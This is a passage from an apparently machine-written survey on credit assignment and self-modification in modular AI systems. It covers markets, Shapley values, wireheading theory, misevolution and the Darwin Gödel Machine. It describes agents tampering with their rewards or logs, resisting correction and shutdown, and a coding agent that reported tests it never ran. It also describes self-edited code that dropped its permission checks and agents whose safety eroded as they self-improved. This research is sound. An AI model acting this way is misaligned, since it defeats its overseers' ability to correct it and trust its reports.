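Holland's scheme can also create money from nothing. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, credit Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis with the first systems to prevent this, which he called Prototypical Self-referential Associating Learning Mechanisms (PSALMs). In these systems, only consumption and outside reward change the total credit. Agents bid for the right to act, and their possible actions include building or modifying other agents and giving them credit. They can therefore learn how to divide credit instead of following a programmer's fixed formula. However, an agent could still take another's money and use it for a while without helping the system.

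In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed computational markets, in which programs buy and sell computing resources and services. They contrasted markets with ecosystems, which don't enforce property rights. Eric Baum drew on this work for the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes how the machine's prices come to estimate the future reward from using each agent.

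In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) set three conditions for an economy of agents: everything has an owner, agents trade only voluntarily, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. If agents also accept only profitable trades, a new agent can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world.

Each agent in their system is a small program with its own wealth. At every step, each agent simulates its actions, estimates the value of the result, and bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner of the world, acts, and collects any reward plus the next winner's bid. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself. A rich agent creates mutated copies, gives them starting money, and takes about a tenth of their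 profits. Agents also pay a tiny tax on every instruction they run, and the system removes those whose wealth falls below their starting money.

### How well Hayek worked

The main test was Blocks World. The system has to copy a stack of coloured blocks, using blocks scattered over three other stacks and moving one at a time. It earns a reward only if it finishes the copy and then signals that it is done.

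| Method | Height of stacks solved |
|---|---|
| Hayek, with a built-in count of correct blocks | 100 almost always; 200 nearly 90% of the time in the best run |
| Hayek, without the count | About 50 |
| Neural network, with the count | 8 |
| Neural network, without the count | 4 |

The experimenters made the task easier for the neural networks by telling them when the stack was complete. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by mutation and recombination, did even worse, solving 70% of three-block problems and 30% of four-block problems.

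In the best Hayek runs, over 1,000 agents specialised without being instructed to. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks, "stackers" added correct ones, and "closers" declared the task finished. Hundreds of agents could act in sequence before any reward arrived. But much of this success depended on the built-in count, which showed agents how close they were to the goal. When Baum and Durdanovic gave agents a way to evolve the exact count themselves, the agents found it, but the runs were perhaps 100 times slower and reached only 20 blocks after a week.

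Hayek made partial progress on other puzzles. It solved 80% of Rubik's cubes scrambled with 20 random quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. In Rush Hour, a game about freeing a car from a traffic jam, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across several runs, but no more than nine in any single run. Genetic programming solved none of the full puzzles.

Baum and Durdanovic also tried breaking their own accounting rules. When agents could create money, sometimes because of bugs, they learned to do that and stopped cooperating on the task. When a higher tax drained money too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. When the system chose winners at random, weighted toward higher bids, it never solved problems with more than six blocks. A passage from Baum's book *What Is Thought?*, quoted in Somers's *Compuchemical Economies* (2010), explains why long chains of agents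 are fragile. Reward has to travel back through every agent in the chain. If money is lost along the way, the early agents go broke, and if agents can create or steal it, they have easier ways to earn than solving the problem.

These experiments are good evidence that accounting rules matter, since the agents' language and tasks stayed the same when the rules changed. The evidence that the design is reliable is weaker. Kwee and colleagues had difficulty reproducing a later version of Hayek. Their reimplementation usually reached stacks of five blocks and then stopped improving. When they started it with five rules known to solve any stack, it reached height 30 within 1,000 problems, but it progressed much more slowly when agents could create children. They suspected that the children disrupted the working rules because new agents always won the auctions. Their version differed from the original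 in several ways, including a fixed reward for stacks of any size, so their results don't show how well the original worked.

They had more success with a task that required memory. Hayek started on the left or right of a small maze and passed through one of two places that looked identical but required opposite moves. One bit of memory was enough to distinguish them. After about 1,000 attempts, Hayek had learned to set the bit before it reached the ambiguous place. The agents that wrote to memory earned nothing directly from the maze, but the agents that moved next paid them. The task was very simple and the solution had one unnecessary memory step, but the result shows that a market can reward memory for a success that comes several steps later.

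### Auctions between learned agents

Hayek's agents changed their bidding formulas only by mutation. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks that learn how much to bid. Their system holds Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Since an agent's own bid doesn't set the price it pays, it gains nothing by bidding less than it thinks the right to act is worth. The winner's profit is

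$$\text{reward now} + \gamma \times \text{winning bid at the next step} - \text{second-highest bid now}$$

where $\gamma$ reduces the value of later income.

Chang and colleagues prove that the auctions have an equilibrium, a set of bids from which no agent can gain by changing only its own bid, in which the whole system acts optimally. In this equilibrium, each agent bids the total reward the system can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. The proof doesn't guarantee that learning agents will find this equilibrium. Suppose one agent's turn is worth 1 and the other's is worth 2. It is also an equilibrium for the first to bid 100 and the second to bid 0, because the worse agent then wins and pays nothing, and its rival would lose money by outbidding it.

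A Vickrey auction can also create money. Suppose the planner bids 100 for memory's notes and its nearest rival bids 5. The planner pays 5, but under the formula memory receives 100, so the other 95 is new money. Memory would then keep almost any rule that attracted this planner, however much it cost to run. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They prevent it in theory by including at least two copies of every agent. The copies value each turn equally, so in equilibrium the top two bids are the same.

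They tested this in a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. Without copies, the agents never learned the best policy under any of three payment rules. Even with copies, the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right when the buyer paid the second-highest bid but the seller received the highest, because the copies' bids included some randomness. The system learned fastest with copies when the buyer paid the second-highest bid and the seller received that same amount.

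In the runs without copies, winners had no equal rivals, and when they paid their own bids, they learned to bid almost nothing. The assistant has only one planner, which could likewise learn to pay memory almost nothing. We could then learn little about memory's notes from its profit. Running two planners would help but would take more computing.

Chang and colleagues also found that their market adapted faster than a single network when the rewards for two goals in a small maze were swapped. Both systems chose among the same trained skills. The market's agents changed fewer of their weights, which suggests that local payments kept learning in one agent from disturbing the others. But the agents learned only when to act, and the skills stayed fixed, so the experiment didn't test modules that rewrite their own learning rules.

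Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, suggest that a market could cover such rewriting too. A trader could alter any part of the learner, including how it learns, and would profit if the change helped. They present this as an intuition that still needs formal results, and report no experiments. They also propose markets in which agents buy only part of the system's state. The planner could then buy travel notes without buying the whole memory, and the price would better indicate which notes were useful.

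A planner buying a note can't judge it before reading it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that a second language model could inspect the note, place the bid and have its context deleted. They also show how, under idealised conditions, a system could calculate prices without waiting for bids to adjust. If one unit of note quality adds half a unit of plan quality, and the executor pays 2 per unit of plan quality, the planner should offer 1 per unit of note quality. This is the same chain of multiplications that trains a neural network. The calculation requires stable prices and knowing how each module affects the next, which may not be possible in an assistant built from separate programs.

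### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

The other approach to internal accounting credits each module with its marginal contribution, which is the reward the whole system earns minus the reward it would earn without that module. This approach needs no prices. Suppose the assistant has a search module, and either memory or search can supply a fact worth 10. Removing just one of them does not change the reward, because the other still supplies the fact. Both therefore have a marginal contribution of zero, although the assistant would lose 10 if both were removed.

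The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by adding the modules one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. If memory comes first, it adds 10 and search adds nothing. If search comes first, the amounts are reversed. Each module therefore gets 5. For a system with a set $N$ of $n$ modules, the value of module $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

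where $v(S)$ is the reward that the modules in $S$ would earn together. If the system earns nothing with no modules, the Shapley values add up to its total reward. Marginal contributions often don't. If the assistant needed both memory and search to produce the fact, each would have a marginal contribution of 10, twice as much in total as the assistant earned. Their Shapley values would still be 5 each.

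But a fair division isn't always a good guide to which changes to keep. Suppose only search could supply the fact at first, and memory then learned to supply it too, at a running cost of 1. The assistant earns the same as before and spends 1 more. Memory's Shapley value rises from 0 to 5, so after its costs it makes a profit of 4 and keeps the change. Its marginal contribution stays at zero, so it would make a loss and drop the change. (If search sometimes failed, a spare source would be useful, and memory's marginal contribution would show it.)

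Marginal contribution gets this case right because what the rest of the system would earn without memory doesn't depend on anything memory does. As long as the other modules stay the same, any change to memory alters its marginal contribution by exactly as much as it alters the total reward. The same reasoning applies to any module, which makes marginal contribution useful for the design problem that Wolpert and Tumer (1999) set out in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, in which many separate learners, with little central control, have to serve one measure of the whole system's success.

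Neither method solves the problem of simultaneous changes. In the earlier example, returning one note instead of five added 20 correct answers and the planner's new check added 25, but the two together lost 60. The Shapley value attributes 32.5 of the lost answers to memory's change and 27.5 to the planner's. By marginal contribution, the losses are 85 and 80. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which proposes Shapley values as training signals for teams of language models, treats a negative value as a sign that the system does better without that member. Here, removing either change helps only if the other remains. If both modules undid their changes, the assistant would return to 540 correct answers, whereas keeping only the planner's change would give 565.

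### The cost of finding the shares

To measure every module's marginal contribution, developers have to run the whole system once, then once more without each module. That takes 4 runs for 3 modules and 21 runs for 20. An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for every combination of modules, which takes 8 runs for 3 modules and 1,048,576 for 20. Each run may have to include hundreds of tasks, because the result of a single task depends partly on luck. Developers can instead estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders in which to add the modules. With 100 orders of 20 modules, they would need at most about 2,000 runs.

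They also have to decide what it means to remove a module. A planner that has always received notes from memory may crash without them, which would make memory look indispensable even if a simple list of recent messages could replace it. A market avoids these comparisons because each module needs only its own payments and costs. It still takes computation, since every agent in Hayek had to simulate its actions before each auction.

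Researchers have recently tried Shapley values in teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method that uses them to train models that plan, reason and use tools together. Across four question-answering benchmarks, its average score was 23.66% higher than that of single-agent methods and 14.05% higher than that of other multi-agent methods. Those figures compare complete training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the Shapley values.

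*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) more directly compares three ways to reward members of a team: by their own success, by the team's result, or by Shapley value. When several members report the same finding, the Shapley rule splits the credit among them, and it counts each wrong claim against the member that made it. A shared team reward would give a careless member as much as a careful one. The comparisons cover 16 held-out document collections but only two random seeds, so they give limited evidence about how much the results vary between training runs. In both projects, researchers use the shares to train the models' behaviour and supply the training procedure themselves. Letting a module use its share to decide whether to keep a new learning rule would be a further step.

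### Paying for later learning

Suppose the log of failed queries described earlier lowers reward by 0.2 per task for 100 tasks and then leads to a better rule that adds 1 per task. Over 1,000 tasks, the log raises total reward by 880. But if developers calculated marginal contribution or the Shapley value from each day's reward, both would show a loss during the first 100 tasks, and the memory module would delete the log.

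They could instead calculate the shares from the reward over all 1,000 tasks, but they would need to know how the assistant would have learned without the log. *Shapley-Coop* (2025), which uses Shapley values to redistribute rewards among self-interested language-model agents, acknowledges that an agent often can't immediately observe the long-term effects of its contribution. The credit may also go to the wrong module. If the planner used memory's log to improve itself, removing memory later wouldn't undo that improvement, so memory would get no credit for it.

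A market can reward such investments if it gives modules a claim on later profits. In one version of Hayek, creation agents wrote or modified other agents and received a share of those agents' profits, but never acted on the world themselves. An agent that created good creators could earn money too. After a week, this system performed 30% to 50% better than a control in which Baum and Durdanovic replaced each new agent with a random mutation, so the creators had learned something about making useful agents. But the creators' methods took so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler Hayek without them, and Baum and Durdanovic judged the approach probably impractical at that stage.

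For the assistant, such a claim might give memory a tenth of the planner's extra profit from any change based on the log. Memory would still need about 20 units of wealth to pay for the log until that profit arrived. Someone would also have to decide which of the planner's changes were based on the log, which is another problem of dividing credit.

### Markets or one outer measure

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues against relying on internal markets, noting that firms compete in markets but mostly run their own departments by authority and planning. It calls a free market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine", because it can compare proposals but someone else has to produce them. Bankruptcy, a slow outer measure that a firm can't talk its way out of, keeps the firm's internal methods in check.

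An outer measure alone gives very little guidance. A company that learned only whether it had gone bankrupt would have to use that one fact to judge millions of decisions. More precise credit can greatly reduce the experience a system needs, if the system has enough computing power to calculate it. The essay compares methods for learning to balance a pole on a cart. PILCO, which builds a model of the environment and traces the reward back through it, can learn the task in about 10 attempts, whereas standard methods can struggle to learn it in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation for much harder tasks.

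The essay favours using both kinds of measure. Its main example is a DeepMind system from 2018 that learned to play capture the flag. Within each game, agents learned from frequent internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Between games, a slower process compared the 30 agents by whether they won. It replaced the weaker agents with altered copies of the stronger ones and adjusted the internal rewards. An agent could collect many points and still lose if it ignored its team, and the slower process selected against the rewards that had encouraged this.

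The assistant could use its internal accounts in the same way, to choose which changes to test, and use the user's ratings of the whole assistant to choose which to keep. The tests described earlier become stricter with each candidate, so using the accounts to discard weak candidates first would save data. Testing against the user's ratings would also catch the case where the planner overvalued memory's notes, which raised memory's profit to 3.5 while the modules' combined profit fell to 7.5. Ratings are too noisy to run this test after every task, so some bad changes would remain for a while. But a bubble in the accounts, or a module that had tampered with its own balance, couldn't by itself make a bad change permanent.

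## What happens when a module can change the measure that judges it?

Testing changes against the user's ratings works only if the memory module can't alter the ratings or the way the assistant counts them. Suppose the assistant's utility function gives 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and the module can replace it with a function that always gives 1. Whether this change looks like an improvement depends on which function scores the assistant's future.

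Write $u_t$ for the utility in force at step $t$, and $\gamma$ for a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. A system can score its whole future by its present utility:

$$u_t(\text{step } t) + \gamma\,u_t(\text{step } t+1) + \gamma^2\,u_t(\text{step } t+2) + \dots$$

Or it can score each step by the utility it will have after that step's change:

$$u_{t+1}(\text{step } t) + \gamma\,u_{t+2}(\text{step } t+1) + \gamma^2\,u_{t+3}(\text{step } t+2) + \dots$$

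If the assistant answers 54% of queries correctly and $\gamma$ is 0.99, keeping the current utility is worth 54 by either sum. Replacing it with a utility that is always 1 is worth 100 by the second sum, the highest possible value. By the first sum, the replacement's value depends on what the successor does. The successor gains nothing by answering correctly, and if it stops answering, the replacement is worth almost nothing.

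### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what follows from each choice by comparing three versions of an idealised agent. The agent can make any change to itself at any step, knows what each change will do, and always takes the action with the highest expected value.

| Agent | Utility that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | What it does |
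|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Present or future (the result is the same) | Adopts a utility that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one, whatever it changes | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The changed one | Makes only changes that cost nothing by its present utility |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a hedonistic agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 permanently. The discounted sum of utilities between 0 and 1 can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this command reaches that maximum, so submitting it is optimal. The agent's later chess moves don't affect the total and can be arbitrarily bad. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to keep running and to stop anyone from restoring the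 old utility. In milder cases, it doesn't resist a shutdown. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

The ignorant agent predicts its future as if its present policy would choose all its later actions. It therefore assigns the same value to two actions that have the same effect on the outside world, even if one of them replaces its policy with a terrible one. An ignorant memory module might free storage by deleting files that include its own retrieval code, because it assumes that the code will still run. Agents tend to be ignorant in this sense if their designers model them as separate from the world they act on.

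Everitt and colleagues prove that every successor the realistic agent installs acts as well as the original agent would have, judged by the original utility. Suppose a successor would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing that successor has a strictly lower expected value than leaving the policy alone, and an optimal agent doesn't install it. Since the successors it does install are also optimal, the same argument applies to the next change. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that produces the same behaviour faster.

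The proof requires that the agent start with an optimal policy and that neither its beliefs nor its utility depend on whether it has modified itself. A real memory module has no optimal policy and can only roughly predict what a new learning rule will do. Even if it scored the future by its present utility, as the realistic agent does, a wrong forecast could still lead it to damage itself. Everitt and colleagues suggest, as a next step for the theory, studying agents that must learn the consequences of their changes.

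### Why an agent might protect its utility

The theorem makes precise an argument by Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals. A goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it, so changing the goal is a loss when judged by the current one. The same reasoning applies to the Gödel machine, which accepts a new utility function only if adopting it scores higher under the old one.

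In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard gave an early proof that an agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain in value. Everitt and colleagues point out that this shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. An ignorant agent also has such a policy, but it has others that it calculates to be equally good and that ruin it. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

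The protection applies to bad utilities as well as good ones. If developers specified the utility wrongly, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. Suppose a memory module's utility was recall, and developers proposed counting correct answers instead. The module would judge the proposal by its effect on recall, and would reject it if it expected recall to fall. Everitt and colleagues describe two related failures. An agent that is supposed to learn its goals from people may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the change by its first guess at those goals. And an agent that explores at random may remove the exploration because it lowers expected utility, even if exploring would have corrected the agent's mistaken beliefs about the world.

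A stable utility function also doesn't guarantee that the agent stays capable. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit, an offer that tests whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the offer as a higher reward than the agent could get any other way, on the condition that it can afterwards take only some default action. A utility maximiser accepts, and if it was mistaken about the reward, it gets very little and can no longer recover.

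### Agents that alter their own inputs

Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers changes to the utility function, but not to the information the function receives. Their realistic chess agent wouldn't set its utility to 1, but it might alter the chessboard program to report a win after every game.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations just before it receives them. They argue that an agent built to maximise reward will set the box to report the highest reward, 1, and that it needn't be certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would earn the full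 reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an assistant with an average reward of 0.54, that is a probability of about 68%.

Ring and Orseau also consider three agents that don't maximise reward. The goal-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching its goal. The prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, though an agent that seeks only knowledge would have no reason to do tasks for users, such as booking trains.

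They note that the Gödel machine would not prevent the use of the box either. If its utility is the total reward it receives, fixing that reward at 1 raises its utility, and a proof that it does so would be correct. To avoid this, Hibbard proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of the signal it receives. The assistant would then count the answers it believed were correct, and a rating it knew it had forged wouldn't change that belief.

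In a second model, the environment can also change the agent's code. A reward-maximising agent that has fixed its reward at 1 can then lose that reward only if its code is changed. Ring and Orseau examine a simple case in which the only alternative program always sets the reward to 0. They argue that the agent's best policy is then the same as that of an agent built only to preserve its own code. This suggests how an agent built for an ordinary task could end up working to survive, though the case is narrow and much of the paper is informal argument.

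*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) extends the analysis to memory. In standard models, the agent has a perfect record of its past, but a real agent's memory is part of the environment, so the environment can alter it. This matters for the assistant because many of the records used to evaluate the memory module are stored in memory.

### A memory module paid per retrieval

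The assistant's memory module may never be able to replace the utility function, but it could still raise its income in the internal accounts without being more useful to the planner. If the accounts pay it 0.1 for each note it returns, then returning fifty notes per query instead of five raises its income from 0.5 to 5, even if the planner needs only one note. Putting the payment formula in the fixed layer wouldn't prevent this, because the module doesn't need to change the formula. Charging the module for its costs would help. Letting the planner set the payment, as in the market schemes, would also help, because the planner could bid less for a padded list.

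Developers might instead reward the module only for notes that a log records as useful. If the log is in the ordinary store, the memory module can mark its own notes as useful. This is plain tampering, and self-modifying programs have done similar things. A rule in Eurisko, an early program that rewrote its own rules, got itself credited with other rules' discoveries, and a recent self-editing coding agent produced logs of tests it had never run. A fixed layer prevents the edit if it contains both the log and the code that writes to the log, but fixing only the evaluator that reads the log does not. Even a protected log records only what the planner appeared to do. If it counts a note as used whenever the note's wording appears in the planner's output, the module could write notes that the planner tends to copy, whether or not they help.

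The third way a module can gain is by making other modules depend on it. Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 10 per task, and would earn 6 without its memory module because the planner can search old emails itself. Memory's marginal contribution is 4. If memory then adopts a format that leads the planner to abandon its own search, the assistant would earn only 1 without memory. Memory's contribution rises to 9, although the assistant still earns 10. Marginal contribution tracks the assistant's reward only while the other modules stay the same, and memory has changed the planner. A fixed layer can stop memory from altering the calculation, but not from lowering the baseline, which is the reward the assistant would earn without memory. A rule that accepts only changes that raise utility would reject this change, but would accept it if it were combined with a small real improvement. Developers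 could reduce the problem by calculating the baseline with a saved copy of the planner.

### A protected measure can still be the wrong one

Keeping the measure fixed doesn't help if it was incomplete to begin with, because a module can lose behaviour the measure omits without tampering with anything. Suppose the assistant asks for confirmation before it sends anything to a stranger, but its utility counts only correct answers and speed. If each accepted change has a 5% chance of accidentally removing the confirmation step, the step has only a 36% chance of remaining after twenty such changes. The chance is even lower if removing the step saves time, because the acceptance rule then favours changes that remove it.

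This loss through selection differs from tampering in where the change happens, which can be easier to establish than whether a module intended it. In tampering, something alters the measure or the records it depends on, sometimes without any plan, as when random mutation gave agents in the Hayek economy a way to create money. In loss through selection, the measure and its records stay intact, but the system retains changes that harm something the measure omits. Restricting access helps prevent tampering, but detecting loss through selection requires tests of the omitted property, so someone has to think of that property first. The learner in Wang and colleagues' polynomial example also had an intact measure but still needed a separate limit on capacity.

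A goal can also erode without the system accepting any change. Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, compares a checkpoint for deliberate self-modifications with the memories and habits from which a mind could rebuild a lost goal. Even a perfect checkpoint doesn't prevent losses from forgetting or corrupted storage. Without a checkpoint, one large approved change can destroy the goal, even if the memories and habits supporting it are good. When a system faces both chosen changes and accidental damage, Goertzel argues that repair between changes must undo more harm than the next round of change and damage adds. Otherwise, the goal can disappear in a finite number of steps, each of which looks harmless. He proposes deleting a goal's written statement from a copy of the system and timing its return, but the essay reports no such measurements. The test also wouldn't show whether the goal was a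 good one.

### Safety lost while performance improves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looks for losses of this kind in agents built on language models. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results. The agents changed their model, memory, tools or workflow to get better at ordinary tasks, and the researchers then tested how safely they behaved.

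| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow for coding | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of past service, sales, medical and financial cases | Harmful choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

In the first result, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising the strategies that had worked. With these summaries in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code, although its underlying model hadn't changed. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The experiment compared a prompt with the summaries to one without them, so it doesn't separate the effect of their content from the effect of the extra text.

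In the workflow experiment, a search procedure improved how an agent writes code over 20 rounds. The winning workflow generated three solutions and combined them or chose among them. On harmful requests, the final step tended to choose the most detailed solution, which could also be the most dangerous. In one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message to simulate the contact.

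The third experiment comes closest to the assistant's situation. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which the agent's memory contained past actions and the feedback each had received. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models, including GPT-5, repeated what had earned good feedback, even when this harmed the user or the business. In a medical case, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the percentages measure how models respond to misleading experience, not how often agents acquire it.

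They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory, and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed about the same until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The rating system had worked as designed. A memory module scored by user ratings could learn the same behaviour and keep it, since its measure would go up.

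Training the model itself reduced safety more slowly. Over runs of 200 steps, models that wrote and solved their own coding problems became less safe, even though the data they generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one of these models' share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

The results on tools are weaker evidence of decline. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But each of the 25 cases targeted a known type of vulnerability, and the experiment didn't compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves. The experiment shows that a system can store an insecure tool and reuse it, but it doesn't show that self-improvement made the agents worse at writing tools.

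### Failures that persist after the tests find them

Adding the missing property to the tests may not be enough if the system doesn't act on the results. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must check permission before they act. A language model repeatedly edits each program to lower its running cost, and an independent record shows whether the program did anything unauthorised and whether it completed the work it was allowed to do. Checking for completed work prevents a program from passing by refusing everything.

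A typical edit makes the program remember that an action was permitted and check again only when the permission's version number changes. This uses less computation and passes all the initial tests. The researchers then introduce delegated permission, which someone further up the chain can withdraw without changing that number. The edited program keeps acting after the permission is withdrawn, while the original remains correct because it checks every time. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe in this way after passing every initial test. Programs edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, and those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by not doing permitted work.

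New tests exposed the failures, but whether the unsafe programs kept running depended on how the system used its scores. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories with components from existing self-improvement systems, which keep an archive of programs and their scores. When the system selected programs using scores from before the new permission rule, the same unsafe programs stayed selected through 100 rounds of editing in 22 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct program. In a matched comparison with 60 rounds, when the system rescored the archive, none of the selected programs were unsafe on the researchers' tests. On new combinations of events, 3 out of 48 were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

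They also found that rechecking the program that runs matters more than rechecking the one the editor works from. In 72 histories, rechecking only the program the editor works from left 22 unsafe programs running at the end. Rechecking only the running program left none on the original tests and 2 on the new combinations, even though the editor sometimes started from unsafe code.

A failure can also persist when the tests are up to date. If the current program and all the proposed replacements fail, a rule that keeps the current program whenever it rejects a proposal will keep a program that has been found unsafe. The two-gate rule and the statistical certificates described earlier have this default. Zhang and colleagues compared it with returning to the original program. In the 14 cases where the current program and every proposal failed, returning to the original always restored safety,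 and keeping the current program never did. If no earlier program passes the current tests either, they recommend pausing until a program passes.

The starting point for repairs also mattered. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 remained unsafe after six generations of editing the current code, compared with one after editing the original. The gap was largest when Qwen3 Coder was the editor.

Self-improvement still helped under these controls. In a separate study of 288 matched sets of runs, systems that applied all the tests from the start, or that went back to an earlier program that still passed, finished with fully correct programs and cut the resources needed to run them by more than 43% on average. But the tasks were small, each began with a correct program, and the researchers supplied the definition of safety and the tests. The savings exclude the resources used for testing, which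 may outweigh them if a program runs only briefly.

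## What have systems that edit their own code, memory or learning rules achieved?

Most current systems that rewrite themselves are coding agents. They use a language model to edit software, so they can also edit the software they run on. Ren and colleagues group self-rewriting systems by what they change. Some retrain the underlying model, which is slow but tends to produce more stable gains. Others change only the scaffold, which is faster and easier to undo. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors belong to the second group.

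### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine would change itself only after a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
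2. Use the logs of the parent's own test runs to propose one general improvement to its design.
3. Have the parent edit its own code to make that improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The acceptance rule in step 4 is lenient, because the new agent doesn't have to score higher than its parent. Its score affects only how often the system later picks it as a parent. In *Hyperagents*, the follow-up to this work, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar selection rule, which gives agent $i$ the weight

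$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{mid})}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{mid}$ is the average score of the three best agents, and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. Suppose $\alpha_{mid}$ is 0.50. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores only 0.40 but has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to build on the weaker agent.

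This lets the search escape the local maxima described earlier. The best agent on SWE-bench, a set of bugs and other issues from real Python projects, had ancestors at rounds 4 and 56 that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded both.

An agent can edit its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say such agents could in principle rewrite the scripts that train their own model, but left this for future work because of the cost.

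### What the evolved agents gained

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, and separately on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. They then tested the best agents with other models and on the benchmark that their search hadn't used.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
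| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the o3-mini model instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

On Polyglot, the gain shrank from 24 points on the search tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark, as one would expect after repeated selection on the same 50 tasks. An agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there, but the agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well to SWE-bench.

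In the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the older model used in the search, but in the evolved scaffold it solved three times as many tasks.

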